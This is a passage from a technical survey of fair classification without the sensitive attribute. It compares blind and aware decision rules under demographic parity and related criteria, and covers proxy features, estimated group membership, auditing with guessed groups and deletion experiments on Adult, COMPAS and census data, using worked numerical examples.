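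Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, turn this procedure into a general method. They start from the unconstrained decisions and give each person a "bias score", which is how much reversing that person's decision would change the gap, divided by the classifier's confidence in the decision. The optimal rule under demographic parity reverses the decisions with the largest scores. In the example, the scores run in the opposite order to the last column of the table. Menon and Williamson's formula gives the same result with λ = 1.08. Its cut-offs are 0.80 for high merit with "A", 0.62 for high merit with "B", 0.38 for low merit with "A" and 0.20 for low merit with "B". Only some high-merit people with Z = "A" lose their places because their chance of success, 0.8, is exactly at their cut-off.

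The 90 rejected people of high merit include 20 members of B. These 20 would be accepted under both the unconstrained rule and the aware rule, but they are rejected under a policy meant to help their group because an irrelevant feature makes them look like members of A. The same feature makes 60 low-merit members of A look like members of B, so they gain a place.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r. The last four columns give the percentage of each kind of person that the best blind rule selects at exact parity.

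| r | Accuracy | Selected in each group | High merit, A | High merit, B | Low merit, A | Low merit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.0% | 70.0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 66.2% | 72.0% | 100 | 100 | 7 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 65.1% | 74.8% | 100 | 100 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 63.4% | 79.0% | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 58.8% | 68.0% | 80 | 87 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

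For r of 0.7 or more, the classifier can close the gap by selecting low-merit people whose Z is "B", without taking a place from anyone of high merit. Because some of these places go to members of A, it has to select more people than the aware rule does, and all of the lost accuracy comes from these extra selections. An aware classifier required to select 74.8 per cent of each group would also be right 65.1 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes a continuous p, which rules out such ties between different rules. At r = 0.6, an aware classifier with the same selection rate of 68 per cent would be right 66.8 per cent of the time, so reordering accounts for 8 of the 8.2 points between the blind rule and the best aware one.

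Low-merit members of B whose Z is "A" gain nothing from the policy at any r between 0.6 and 0.9. At r = 0.9 they make up a tenth of the low-merit members of B, while the other nine tenths have a two-in-three chance of a place. An irrelevant feature therefore decides which members of B benefit, although this is not strictly reordering, since everyone involved has the same chance of success. If merit varied continuously, there would be people on both sides of each cut-off, and reordering would begin as soon as r fell below 1.

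### What a better proxy is worth

Z does not improve an aware classifier's accuracy at any r. For the blind classifier, raising r from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 4.6 points of accuracy, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another 2.8. In this example, the incentive to collect features that predict only the group is therefore strongest where the existing proxies are poor. But Z doesn't help the blind classifier until r reaches about 0.55, because below that the best it can do at exact parity is to select everyone.

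A better proxy benefits some applicants as well as the employer. At r = 0.7, the 20 high-merit members of B regain their places. Someone who wants sex deleted to protect women who apply therefore has a reason to want other features that reveal it. This conflicts with keeping applicants' sex private, if that was also an aim.

Economists had described the same mechanism in university admissions. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, compared "sighted" policies, which may use an applicant's race, with "blind" ones, which may not. As long as the pool of applicants stays the same, a blind college that wants a more diverse class shifts weight from academic traits, which predict performance, to social traits that stand in for race. Using data on students at several selective American colleges, they estimated that in the short run, before applicants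 respond to the policy, blindness reduces efficiency about as much as ignoring standardised test scores would.

### How the predictions line up

The cost of parity depends on how the predictions of success line up with the predictions of the group. Menon and Williamson express this in a formula for the lowest possible cost. With c = 0.5, and leaving aside ties, the accuracy lost is

2 × E[|η(X) − 0.5|, counted only where the correction reverses the decision].

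The rule reverses a decision only when the correction λ(η_S − c̄) has the same sign as η − 0.5 and is larger in magnitude. Parity therefore reduces accuracy most when the people with high chances of success also look like members of the favoured group and their chances are far from 0.5. At r = 0.7, for example, the rule reverses decisions on 29 per cent of people, each with an η of 0.3, so accuracy falls by 2 × 0.29 × 0.2, or 11.6 percentage points. If η and η_S disagree about most people, the unconstrained classifier already has a small gap, and a moderate fairness requirement may not reduce accuracy.

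Menon and Williamson illustrate alignment with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above 0 succeeds, and everyone with x above some value t belongs to group 1. If t = 0, success and group membership coincide, so the unconstrained gap is 100 points and no classifier can exceed 50 per cent accuracy under exact parity. If t = 0.5, the gap is 67 points and accuracy under parity can reach 83 per cent. The feature fully encodes the group in both cases, so the difference comes from alignment alone.

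They add that fairness has less effect when the features together carry little information about the group. The worked example is consistent with this, even though parity there required a greater sacrifice as Z became less informative, because Z is only one of the two features. Merit alone is enough to guess the group correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the unconstrained rule, which uses only merit, has a gap of 40 points whatever r is. Weakening Z leaves that gap in place and removes the means of closing it with little sacrifice.

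For the same reason, a single figure for how well the features predict the group can be misleading. In the example, the best guess at the group is right 70 per cent of the time at r = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, because Z is too weak to change the guess based on merit. Yet accuracy under parity rises from 55 to 58.8 to 63.4 per cent across these values. To predict how much deletion will reduce accuracy under parity, one has to know which features carry the information about the group, and in particular whether any of it comes from features other than the ones that predict success.

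### When the features reveal nothing

At r = 0.5, Z is pure noise, but merit still carries some information about S. The opposite extreme from full encoding is when X as a whole is independent of S. Every record then has η_S(x) = π, so the correction is zero everywhere. Any blind rule selects the same share of each group because both groups have the same mix of records. A blind classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity automatically, with no loss of accuracy.

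If the features together carry no information about the sensitive attribute, every classifier that uses only those features satisfies parity, including the most accurate one. Lipton and colleagues remark that if the proxies contain no such information, a classifier can satisfy parity only through a "trivial solution", such as selecting everyone or nobody. This is wrong if taken literally as a statement about all the features.

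The remark does describe the worked example at r = 0.5, where the useful feature is correlated with the group and no other feature is available to compensate. The parity gap is 0.4 times the difference between the shares of high-merit and low-merit people selected. Parity therefore forces the classifier to select the same share of each level, and the best it can do is select everyone. This result depends on merit having only two levels. With the three kinds of work history, an employer could select two thirds of the applicants with an unbroken history, everyone with a long break and nobody with a short one. That rule is nontrivial and satisfies parity, since it selects 56.7 per cent of both men and women, though hardly anyone would defend it.

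Deleting S can reduce accuracy even when X is independent of S. Deletion is harmless if S also adds nothing to the prediction of success once X is known, because p then equals η, its distribution is the same in both groups, and the blind and aware frontiers coincide. But suppose that half of each group has a trait that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 in group A and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in group B. The trait reveals nothing about the group. An aware classifier can select people with the trait from A and people without it from B, which satisfies parity and is right 80 per cent of the time. A blind classifier can only give everyone a 50 per cent chance of success, so it is right only half the time. Deletion therefore lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, and would do so even without the parity requirement.

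### Large corrections and limited data

These figures assume exact values of η and η_S. In practice the classifier has to estimate both, and errors in the estimates matter more when the proxy is weak. In the worked example, λ is 0.40 at r = 1, 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 1.08 at r = 0.6. Since the formula multiplies η_S by λ, an error of 5 percentage points in the estimated chance of belonging to A moves the cut-off by 2 points at r = 1 and by more than 5 at r = 0.6.

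Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, call the extra loss the "cost of group-blindness". They use equal opportunity, which applies only to the would-be successes. For an aware classifier, their counterpart of λ stays below a fixed bound even as the permitted gap α shrinks to zero. For a blind classifier, it grows in proportion to 1/α in some populations. The blind classifier also has to learn to predict the group, which adds another source of error. Hou and Zhang prove that if the requirement is too strict for the amount of data, every method's error stays well above that of the best fair classifier in some populations.

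In one of their simulations, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for adjusting the correction, they tightened the permitted gap from 20 points to 8. The error rate of the best possible blind classifier rose from 21.7 to 26.3 per cent, and that of their trained classifier rose from 25.3 to 31.2 per cent. The trained classifier's error rate was higher partly because their method includes a safety margin, designed to keep the gap within the limit in 95 per cent of runs. Two rival methods had lower error rates but often exceeded the limit.

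A training method may also lead to the wrong rule, because most methods replace the count of errors and the parity gap with smooth functions that are easier to minimise. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, show that minimising the smooth version leads to the best fair rule only if the slopes of the two functions at zero satisfy certain conditions. A function that works well for accuracy alone can fail when combined with one for fairness. Menon and Williamson propose avoiding the problem by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then inserting both into the formula. The developer can then change λ without retraining either model.

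### Equal opportunity and several attributes

Under equal opportunity, the best blind rule selects a person if

η(x) × [1 − (λ/P(Y = 1)) × (η_S|Y(x) − c̄)] > c,

where η_S|Y(x) is the chance that the person belongs to group 1 given the features and given success. The correction now multiplies η instead of being added to the cut-off, so it weighs most on people who are likely to succeed. If the group is known, the rule again becomes a constant cut-off for each group.

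In the worked example, this changes whom the aware rule misclassifies. It now rejects 38 per cent of the high-merit members of A instead of selecting low-merit members of B, and its accuracy happens to stay at 67 per cent. The blind rule at r = 0.6 hardly changes. It selects everyone of low merit whose Z is "B", rejects 34 per cent of the high-merit people whose Z is "A", and has an accuracy of 58.7 per cent.

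If the remaining features are independent of the group, a classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity but may not satisfy equal opportunity. For example, if a blind classifier selects everyone who has the trait that helps people in A and hurts people in B, it selects half of each group. Among people who would succeed, however, it selects 80 per cent of those in A and only 20 per cent of those in B.

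Equalised odds also requires the groups to have equal selection rates among the people who would fail. Chen and colleagues show that each person then needs two bias scores, and that the best rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two is large enough. Tightening the tolerance can undo some reversals. In their synthetic example, the rule reversed some people's decisions at a tolerance of 15 points but not at 1 point.

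With several sensitive attributes, the correction has one term for each group. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, derived a rule of this form that also covers overlapping groups, such as women and Black applicants, and showed how to compute the weights efficiently. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) generalises Menon and Williamson's rule to several attributes, for limits on either the difference or the ratio between a group's rate and the overall rate. It also distinguishes independent fairness, which compares men with women and, separately, Black with white applicants, from intersectional fairness, which compares every combination of sex and race. If the four combinations are equally common, an employer who selects every Black man and white woman but no Black women or white men would satisfy independent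 fairness but not intersectional fairness.

Intersectional fairness is harder for a blind classifier to achieve, because it has to estimate the chance that a person belongs to each combination of sensitive attributes. The rule divides that chance by the combination's share of the population. For a combination with a 2 per cent share, an error of one percentage point in the estimated chance becomes an error of 0.5 after the division, before any weight is applied. In the 2025 experiments, the difference between blind and aware classifiers was larger on COMPAS than on Adult, probably because COMPAS has fewer records for estimating these chances.

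## Using an estimated group in place of the recorded one

The best blind classifier under demographic parity adjusts each person's cut-off according to their probability of belonging to each group. Many organisations want a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. The score might be a predicted salary, or a credit score to which each lender applies its own cut-off. For a score, demographic parity requires the same distribution of scores in every group, so that any cut-off selects the same share of each group.

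### The best fair score

If sex is available and squared error measures accuracy, the best fair score depends on a person's rank within their own group. It is the average of the predicted outcomes at that rank in each group, weighted by group size. In the employer example, where the chance of success runs evenly from 0.2 to 1 among men and from 0 to 0.8 among women, the median man has 0.6 and the median woman 0.4, so both receive 0.5. Every man's score falls by 0.1 and every woman's rises by 0.1, so the order within each sex stays the same.

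Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterised the best blind score for two groups. It depends on a record x only through two numbers. One is η(x), the expected outcome. The other, up to a constant factor, is

Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x)/π − P(S = 0 | X = x)/(1 − π),

where π is group 1's share of the population. Δ is positive for records that are more common in group 1, negative for those more common in group 0, and zero for those equally common in both. A feature that has nothing to do with the outcome can therefore change a person's score by changing Δ.

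The groups' scores can differ only because some records are more common in one group than in the other. The best score matches the surplus of group 1's typical records with the surplus of group 0's, and gives both records in a matched pair the same value:

(|Δ₂|η₁ + |Δ₁|η₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

Suppose a record with η = 0.7 and Δ = 0.5 is paired with one that has η = 0.4 and Δ = −1. Both receive a score of 0.6, so the first moves by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The first moves less because its group is more ambiguous. It is shared by more people for each person by which one group outnumbers the other, so changing its score reduces accuracy more. Records with Δ = 0 keep their η. The best matching minimises the total squared change, which is an optimal transport problem. This problem has no general formula in the blind case, so a developer has to solve it numerically.

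Divol and Gaucher also prove that a blind score cannot both satisfy parity and preserve the order of η within each group, if η violates parity and no record determines a person's group with certainty. Ties between people with different η count as failures, so a constant score does not work. Suppose some blind score met both conditions. Within each group, η would then be an increasing function of the score. Every record occurs in both groups, so the function would be the same for both. But the score has the same distribution in each group, so η would too, which contradicts the assumption that η violates parity.

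A corresponding result holds for yes-or-no decisions. Unless the correction only adds people to those selected or only removes them, somebody loses a place while another member of the same group, whom the unconstrained rule would have rejected, gains one.

### One score for several cut-offs

An organisation with a score usually expects to use it at more than one cut-off. Suppose an employer's gain from selecting an applicant equals the applicant's chance of success minus some bar, so that the employer loses when the chance is below the bar. The table lists four kinds of record, covering 300 men and 300 women, and gives the best blind decisions under exact parity at two bars. The example is similar to but simpler than one by Divol and Gaucher.

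| Record | Men | Women | Chance of success | Bar at 40% | Bar at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 75% | Reject | Select |
| B | 130 | 70 | 65% | Select | Reject |
| C | 20 | 80 | 75% | Select | Select |
| D | 70 | 130 | 15% | Reject | Reject |

With the bar at 70 per cent, only A and C clear it, and they contain 100 men and 100 women, so no correction is necessary. With the bar at 40 per cent, B also clears it, but A, B and C together contain 230 men and 170 women. The employer can restore parity by dropping A, dropping B or adding D. Dropping A loses 100 × 0.35 = 35, while dropping B or adding D loses 200 × 0.25 = 50. The employer therefore drops A, so lowering the bar causes applicants with a 75 per cent chance of success to lose their places.

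No single score can reproduce both columns, because lowering the cut-off on a score never removes anyone already selected. Divol and Gaucher call a problem nested if everyone the best fair classifier selects at one bar is also selected at any lower bar. In a nested problem, applying any bar to the best fair score gives the best fair classifier for that bar. If the problem is not nested, this fails for at least one bar. A credit bureau that sells one blind score to many lenders may therefore be unable to serve them all equally well.

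Aware problems are always nested. The average of the groups' cut-offs, weighted by group size, equals the bar, so raising the bar must raise at least one cut-off. The classifier then selects fewer people from that group, and to maintain parity it must select fewer from the other group too.

### Settling for a smaller gap

Exact parity may reduce accuracy more than a developer will accept. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) extend the matching of records to partial fairness and use one set of formulas for aware and blind scores. They minimise the average squared change from η plus λ times a measure of unfairness. An aware score is the special case in which the sensitive attribute is one of the features, so Δ takes only two values.

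They work out two measures, the squared Wasserstein distance and the total variation distance. The first is the average squared distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For blind scores, the penalty they use is an upper bound on this distance. The total variation distance, here applied to scores instead of features, depends only on how much the two distributions overlap.

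The choice of penalty matters a good deal to individuals. If the records with expected outcomes of 0.7 and 0.4 stay matched, the Wasserstein penalty with λ = 2/3 gives them scores of 0.65 and 0.50, halfway to the common value of 0.6. Under the total variation penalty, moving the two scores closer doesn't reduce the penalty unless they become equal. Making them equal increases the loss by 0.3² / 1.5 = 0.06, so both records receive 0.6 if λ is above 0.06 and keep their original scores if it is below.

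For an aware score, the Wasserstein penalty produces a weighted average of each person's ordinary score and fair score, with the same weights for everyone. Halfway to parity, each man in the employer example loses 0.05 and each woman gains 0.05. This result was already known, but the blind formulas for partial fairness are new.

Generali Lince and colleagues call the Wasserstein penalty egalitarian, because it spreads the adjustment over everyone, and the total variation penalty sufficientarian, after the view that what matters is people having enough. The second label fits loosely, because the penalty has no standard of what is enough. It equalises the pairs that are easiest to equalise and leaves the largest differences unchanged.

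The same formulas apply to a developer who has an unreliable record of the attribute. The developer treats the record as another feature, which makes Δ more informative. A guess that the developer computes from the existing features adds no information, because Δ already reflects everything those features reveal about the attribute.

### Why guessing each person's group fails

A common shortcut is to assign each person to the more probable group and treat that guess as the recorded attribute. Generali Lince and colleagues show by counterexample that a score can have identical distributions in the two guessed groups and still violate parity between the true ones. They suspect that the result is folklore, but they found no earlier statement of it.

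The example has 100 members each of groups A and B, and one feature, x, which is also the expected outcome. Eighty members of A are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20 between 0.75 and 1. In B, 60 people are spread between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40 between 0.75 and 1. The best guess of a person's group is A if x is below 0.5 and B if it is above, which is right for 90 per cent of people. The most accurate score with parity between the guessed groups adds 0.3 to x for everyone in guessed group A and subtracts 0.2 for everyone else. All scores then lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and an employer selects people who score above 0.55.

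| | Guessed A | Guessed B | True A | True B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 20 points. The guess is wrong only for 20 members of A, but all 20 have high scores, so counting them as members of B hides both A's advantage and B's disadvantage. The correction still reduces the gap in this example. An employer who picked the 100 people with the highest x would have selected 20 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B, a gap of 60 points in B's favour. The correction changes this to a gap of 20 points in A's favour.

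Using the guessed group in an aware formula can fail too. In a second example, x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B, and the best guess is again "A" below 0.5. Given the true group, the aware formula would put half of each group in the upper half of the scale. Given the guess, it puts 25 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B there. These are the people with x above 0.75, the same people an employer with that many places would have selected without any correction.

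The alternative is to use the estimated probability of each group throughout. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) restricts the score to a grid of possible values, so that parity becomes a finite list of linear conditions on how often each group receives each value. The method checks these conditions with the estimated probabilities. It allows more than two groups and adjusts an existing model using records without outcomes.

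Generali Lince and colleagues compared their method with this one on two tasks: predicting first-year grades for 20,649 American law students, with race as the sensitive attribute, and predicting violent crime in 1,994 American communities. Their method matched or beat it on both datasets. The guessing shortcut had a strictly worse trade-off than Chzhen and colleagues' method on the community data. The Wasserstein penalty gave better trade-offs than the total variation penalty even when total variation was the measure of unfairness. This is probably due to estimation error, because with exact knowledge of the population, the total variation penalty should do at least as well on its own measure.

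### Measuring a gap without recorded groups

Measuring the unfairness of a finished classifier is easier than training a fair one, but guesses about group membership can also mislead an auditor. In the work-history example, an employer who selects everyone with an unbroken history takes 70 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The best guess is that everyone selected is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the auditor reports a gap of 100 points instead of 30. In the example with groups A and B, the same method gave a gap of 0 points instead of 20.

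Counting people in fractions avoids this error. Each person with an unbroken history counts as 0.64 of a man and 0.36 of a woman, and likewise for the other histories. Among 100 men and 100 women, 110 people have unbroken histories, and they add up to 70 men and 40 women. The estimated rates are therefore 70 and 40 per cent, which is exactly right. In symbols, if ŝ(x) is the probability of belonging to the group,

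the group's selection rate = E[ŝ(X)Ŷ] / E[ŝ(X)].

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, credit this finding to Jiahao Chen and co-authors, who in 2019 worked out the bias caused by thresholding the probabilities and showed that using the probabilities directly gives an unbiased estimate. The result requires ŝ to be the true probability given the same features the classifier uses. A lender that estimates race from surname and address alone is therefore not guaranteed an unbiased estimate if its credit model also uses income.

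Without that condition, the data may be compatible with very different gaps. Suppose an auditor knows only that 60 of 100 applicants are men and that the employer selected 50 of the 100. The number of men selected could be anything from 10, which would be 17 per cent of the men and every woman, to 50, which would be 83 per cent of the men and no women. Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved more generally that, with estimated groups, the true gap is usually impossible to determine without strong assumptions. They derived the narrowest range of gaps consistent with the data, and an honest auditor would report that range instead of a single figure.

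### Training with an estimated group

Enforcing parity is harder because training searches through many classifiers for one with a small estimated gap. If the estimate is too low for some of them, the search will tend to find those. An estimate that works for one finished classifier may therefore fail for the classifier that training produces.

Diana and colleagues consider an organisation that has records of the sensitive attribute and trains an estimate of it, which they call a proxy, for others who lack those records. They show that the estimate ŝ has to be multiaccurate but does not have to identify individuals well. Multiaccuracy means that in each of a large collection of sets of people, the average of ŝ equals the true share of group members. For demographic parity, the collection needs one set for each classifier the developer might choose, containing the people that classifier would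 select. The formula for the selection rate is then correct for every candidate classifier, so training with ŝ leads to the same classifier as training with the recorded attribute. If the estimated rates are off by at most α, the true gap in selection rates between groups exceeds the estimated gap by at most 2α.

This can hold even when the group is very hard to predict. In the extreme case, the features reveal nothing about sex and half the applicants are women. An estimate of 0.5 for everyone identifies women no better than chance, but it gives the correct share of women in any set that a blind classifier could select. In the earlier example with merit and the feature Z, the estimate could give everyone of high merit a 0.7 chance of belonging to group A and everyone of low merit a 0.3 chance. This estimate ignores Z, so it gives the exact gap for any classifier that uses only merit but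 may not for one that also uses Z.

Fairness measures that depend on the outcome require more of the estimate than parity does. Equalising error rates requires an estimate that is right on average among the people each classifier gets wrong, and nobody knows who they are when the classifier makes its decisions. Even the true probability P(S | X) is guaranteed to work only if the outcome and the group are independent given the features. If men and women with identical records succeed at different rates, a classifier's errors will fall unevenly on them in a way that cannot be detected from P(S | X). Parity does not require this independence, because selection depends only on the features.

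Even a perfect estimate leads the developer only to the best blind rule, not the aware one. The guarantee also assumes that the first organisation trained the estimate on people similar to those the developer will assess. An estimate trained on names and addresses from one region could be wrong on average in another.

### Guarantees from a guess with a known error rate

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) applies multiaccuracy to predictions of the outcome rather than of the group. Here, a model is multiaccurate if its average prediction matches the average outcome in every sensitive group. It is multicalibrated if, within every group, the average outcome among people given the same prediction matches that prediction. Neither property implies parity between groups, such as equal error rates. In the paper's example of breast cancer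 screening, older women are generally at higher risk, and equalising error rates across ages could mean missing more of their cancers.

Their auditor has features and outcomes but no groups, and receives from someone else a yes-or-no guess at membership of each group, along with its error rate ε. The bound is

violation in the true group ≤ violation in the guessed group + min(ε, √(ε × MSE)),

where MSE is the model's mean squared error. The two violations can differ only through people whom the guess misplaces. They make up a share ε of the population, and no prediction is off by more than 1, so the difference is at most ε. The square root comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and gives a tighter limit when the model predicts outcomes better than the guess predicts groups.

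A developer can also use the bound to correct a model. If the developer adjusts the model until its violation in every guessed group is below the smallest of the earlier violations, without increasing the squared error, the worst-case violation in the true groups cannot rise. Bharti and colleagues tried this with decision trees on Californian census records and on chest X-rays.

| Prediction | Attribute withheld | Bound before | Bound after |
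|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

In the insurance data, one feature recorded whether the person had given birth in the past year, which helped in estimating their sex. Adjustment barely improved two other X-ray models, which started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12.

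These guarantees are weaker for small groups than they appear, because the definition multiplies a group's average error by its share of the population. For a group that makes up 30 per cent of the population, a bound of 0.13 still allows the average prediction to be off by 43 percentage points. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, the violation would be at most 0.03 even if every prediction were completely wrong, so a bound of 0.13 places no limit on the group's error. The error rate of the guess can also mislead when a group is small. It was only 2.7 per cent for Black women in the income data, but a guess that never placed anyone in a group would have an error rate equal to that group's share of the population.

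## Experiments that delete the attribute and change nothing else

The simplest policy, fairness through unawareness, deletes the sensitive attribute S without estimating anyone's group or trying to reduce the parity gap. The gap may therefore shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on how far the remaining features act as proxies for S. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect.

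### How the other features take over

Suppose that an outcome y follows

y = α + βx + γs + noise,

where s is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the noise is uncorrelated with both x and s. Split s into a part that x predicts and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with x:

s = a + δx + r, where δ = cov(x, s)/var(x).

Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (α + γa) + (β + γδ)x + (γr + noise).

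The last bracket is uncorrelated with x, so a regression of y on x alone finds the coefficient

β + γ·cov(x, s)/var(x).

Economists call the second term omitted-variable bias.

In this example, there are equal numbers of men and women, and x is years of experience. Men average 6 years and women 4, and the variance within each sex is 3, so the overall variance is 4 and the covariance of x with s is 0.5. Performance ratings follow 30 + 2x + 8s, so men are rated 8 points higher than women with the same experience. Removing s raises the coefficient on experience from 2 to 2 + 8 × 0.5/4 = 3. In the second column of figures, women have the 8-point advantage instead, and ratings follow 38 + 2x − 8s.

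| | Men rated 8 higher at equal experience | Women rated 8 higher at equal experience |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on experience, aware | 2 | 2 |
| Coefficient on experience, blind | 3 | 1 |
| Average aware score, men and women | 50 and 38 | 42 and 46 |
| Average blind score, men and women | 47 and 41 | 45 and 43 |

In the first case, deletion raises the average woman's score by 3 points and lowers the average man's by 3. But a woman with x years of experience sees her score change by x − 1, and a man by x − 9, so women with less than one year lose points and men with more than nine gain them. In the second case, deletion lowers the average woman's score by 3 points, and the blind model scores men higher even though women have the higher ratings. Deletion tends to help groups that do worse than their other features predict and to harm groups that do better.

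Dropping S from a linear model with any number of features has the same effect as replacing S with the best linear guess at it from the other features. On average, that guess is higher for men than for women by R², the share of the variance in S that the features explain (0.25 here). If the other features alone would put men ahead by G points, the gap is G + γ in the aware model and G + γR² in the blind one. The mean squared error rises by γ²π(1 − π)(1 − R²), where π is the men's share of the population. This increase is 12 in both cases above. If a weighted sum of the features encodes S fully, R² is 1 and deletion changes nothing. The lower R² is, the more of γ deletion removes from the gap and the more it increases the error.

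Yes-or-no decisions can lose less than this suggests, because an error in the score matters only if it moves someone across the cut-off.

### Recovering the deleted attribute

Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, removed the sensitive attributes from three standard datasets: Adult, the German credit records, and a set of crime statistics for American communities. They trained classifiers to predict the outcome from the remaining features. To measure how much information about the deleted attributes remained, they trained separate classifiers to predict those attributes from the same features. They also made a version of Adult without the features that correlated strongly with any sensitive attribute. The table gives their results when both kinds of classifier used XGBoost, a method that combines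 many decision trees.

| Data | Deleted attribute | AUC of the guess | Gap in recorded outcomes (points) | Gap in blind decisions (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.94 | 19.9 | 18.8 | 87.0% |
| Adult, proxies also removed | Sex | 0.79 | 19.9 | 10.6 | 83.8% |
| Crime | Race | 0.99 | 55.4 | 65.7 | 85.0% |
| German credit | Sex | 0.71 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 79.0% |

On Adult, the guess at marital status had an AUC of 0.99, probably because the records still contain a relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife". The German figures are shaky because the test set had only 100 people, 69 of them men. The three guessing methods were correct for 69 to 73 of them, hardly better than calling everyone a man.

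Cornacchia and colleagues report no model that kept the sensitive attribute, so their figures can't establish their conclusion that deleting it did not make the models fairer. The figures do show that a model without the attribute can reproduce nearly all of the recorded gap between men and women on Adult, and can exceed the recorded gap between racial groups on the crime data.

They also devised a test for a model whose inner workings are hidden. For each person the model rejects, a program generates 100 altered versions of the record that the model would accept, and the sex-guessing classifier labels them. On Adult, for all seven ordinary blind models, the label switched more often for rejected women than for rejected men, by 67 to 74 percentage points. A woman's record usually had to look like a man's before the model accepted it. This is good evidence that the features that predict income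 are aligned with those that predict sex. It is weaker evidence of discrimination, because longer working hours, for example, could raise the predicted income and make the record look male even if the model weighed hours correctly.

One comparison in the same results gives some support to the argument for deletion. On the Adult dataset, a blind logistic regression was 81.0 per cent accurate with a parity gap of 29.5 points, while a blind decision tree was 81.6 per cent accurate with a gap of 14.6 points.

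### Near-ties and logistic regression

Höltgen and Oliver explain how models with almost the same accuracy can treat groups so differently. Their main theorem gives the largest share of decisions that a classifier can change, relative to the most accurate one, while losing at most ε of accuracy. It reaches this maximum by reversing the decisions closest to a 50 per cent chance of success first, and continuing until it has lost ε. Suppose that four kinds of record are equally common and have chances of 40, 40, 55 and 70 per cent. The most accurate classifier selects the last two. Rejecting the people at 55 per cent as well reverses a quarter of all decisions but lowers accuracy by only 2 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 2.5 points. If those people are all men, and men are half the population, the men's selection rate falls by 50 points. The parity gap could not move further, since Höltgen and Oliver also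 prove that it can change by at most the share of reversed decisions divided by the smaller group's share of the population.

This agrees with the accuracy-fairness frontier, which is nearly flat at the end with no fairness requirement. But it doesn't show that deleting S leads to one of the fairer models. To show that, Höltgen and Oliver use logistic regression, which gives S a single coefficient and so shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. A shift that raises a 90 per cent chance to 95 per cent also raises a 50 per cent chance, the usual cut-off, to 68 per cent. A coefficient that fits the average difference between groups can therefore produce a much larger difference in decisions.

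They illustrate this with census records from New York, predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 from education alone, with and without sex.

| Model | Education needed, men | Education needed, women | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | Associate's degree | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Aware boosted trees | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
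| Blind logistic regression | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Deleting sex lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point and turns a gap of 26.5 points in men's favour into one of 6 points in women's favour. In the linear model, G favours women, who are more often highly educated in these data, while γ favours men. Education encodes sex too weakly to preserve much of γ. The boosted trees, a more flexible method, reduce the 26.5-point gap to 17.7 points while keeping sex as an input, and are the most accurate of the three models. Some of the disparity in the first row therefore comes from the inflexibility of logistic regression.

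A further theorem quantifies the effect of setting the coefficient for women, c, to zero in an aware logistic regression where c is negative. The other coefficients stay the same, so this is a form of masking after training rather than retraining without the column. The only decisions that change are those on women whose log-odds were between c and 0. The parity gap falls by exactly the share of women in that band, provided that women's rate of positive decisions stays below men's. On the national income data c was −0.86, so the band covered predicted probabilities from 30 to 50 per cent. It contained 6.9 per cent of the population, or about 14 per cent of women, so the gap would fall by about 14 points. Höltgen and Oliver say that accuracy would change by at most 0.7 points, but this does not follow from their formula. If the aware model's probabilities are right on average within the band,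 the loss could be as high as 6.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.30), or about 2.8 points.

In one study, researchers retrained logistic regression and boosted-tree models without the sensitive attribute. They deleted sex or race from two large census datasets, one for income and one for employment, and gender or citizenship from 69,372 records of Swiss job seekers. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1 per cent of its original value, and sometimes rose. The parity gap shrank by between 15 and 80 per cent, but only by about 20 per cent for race in the census data. The two census datasets have more than a million records each, so the effect is unlikely to be due to small samples.

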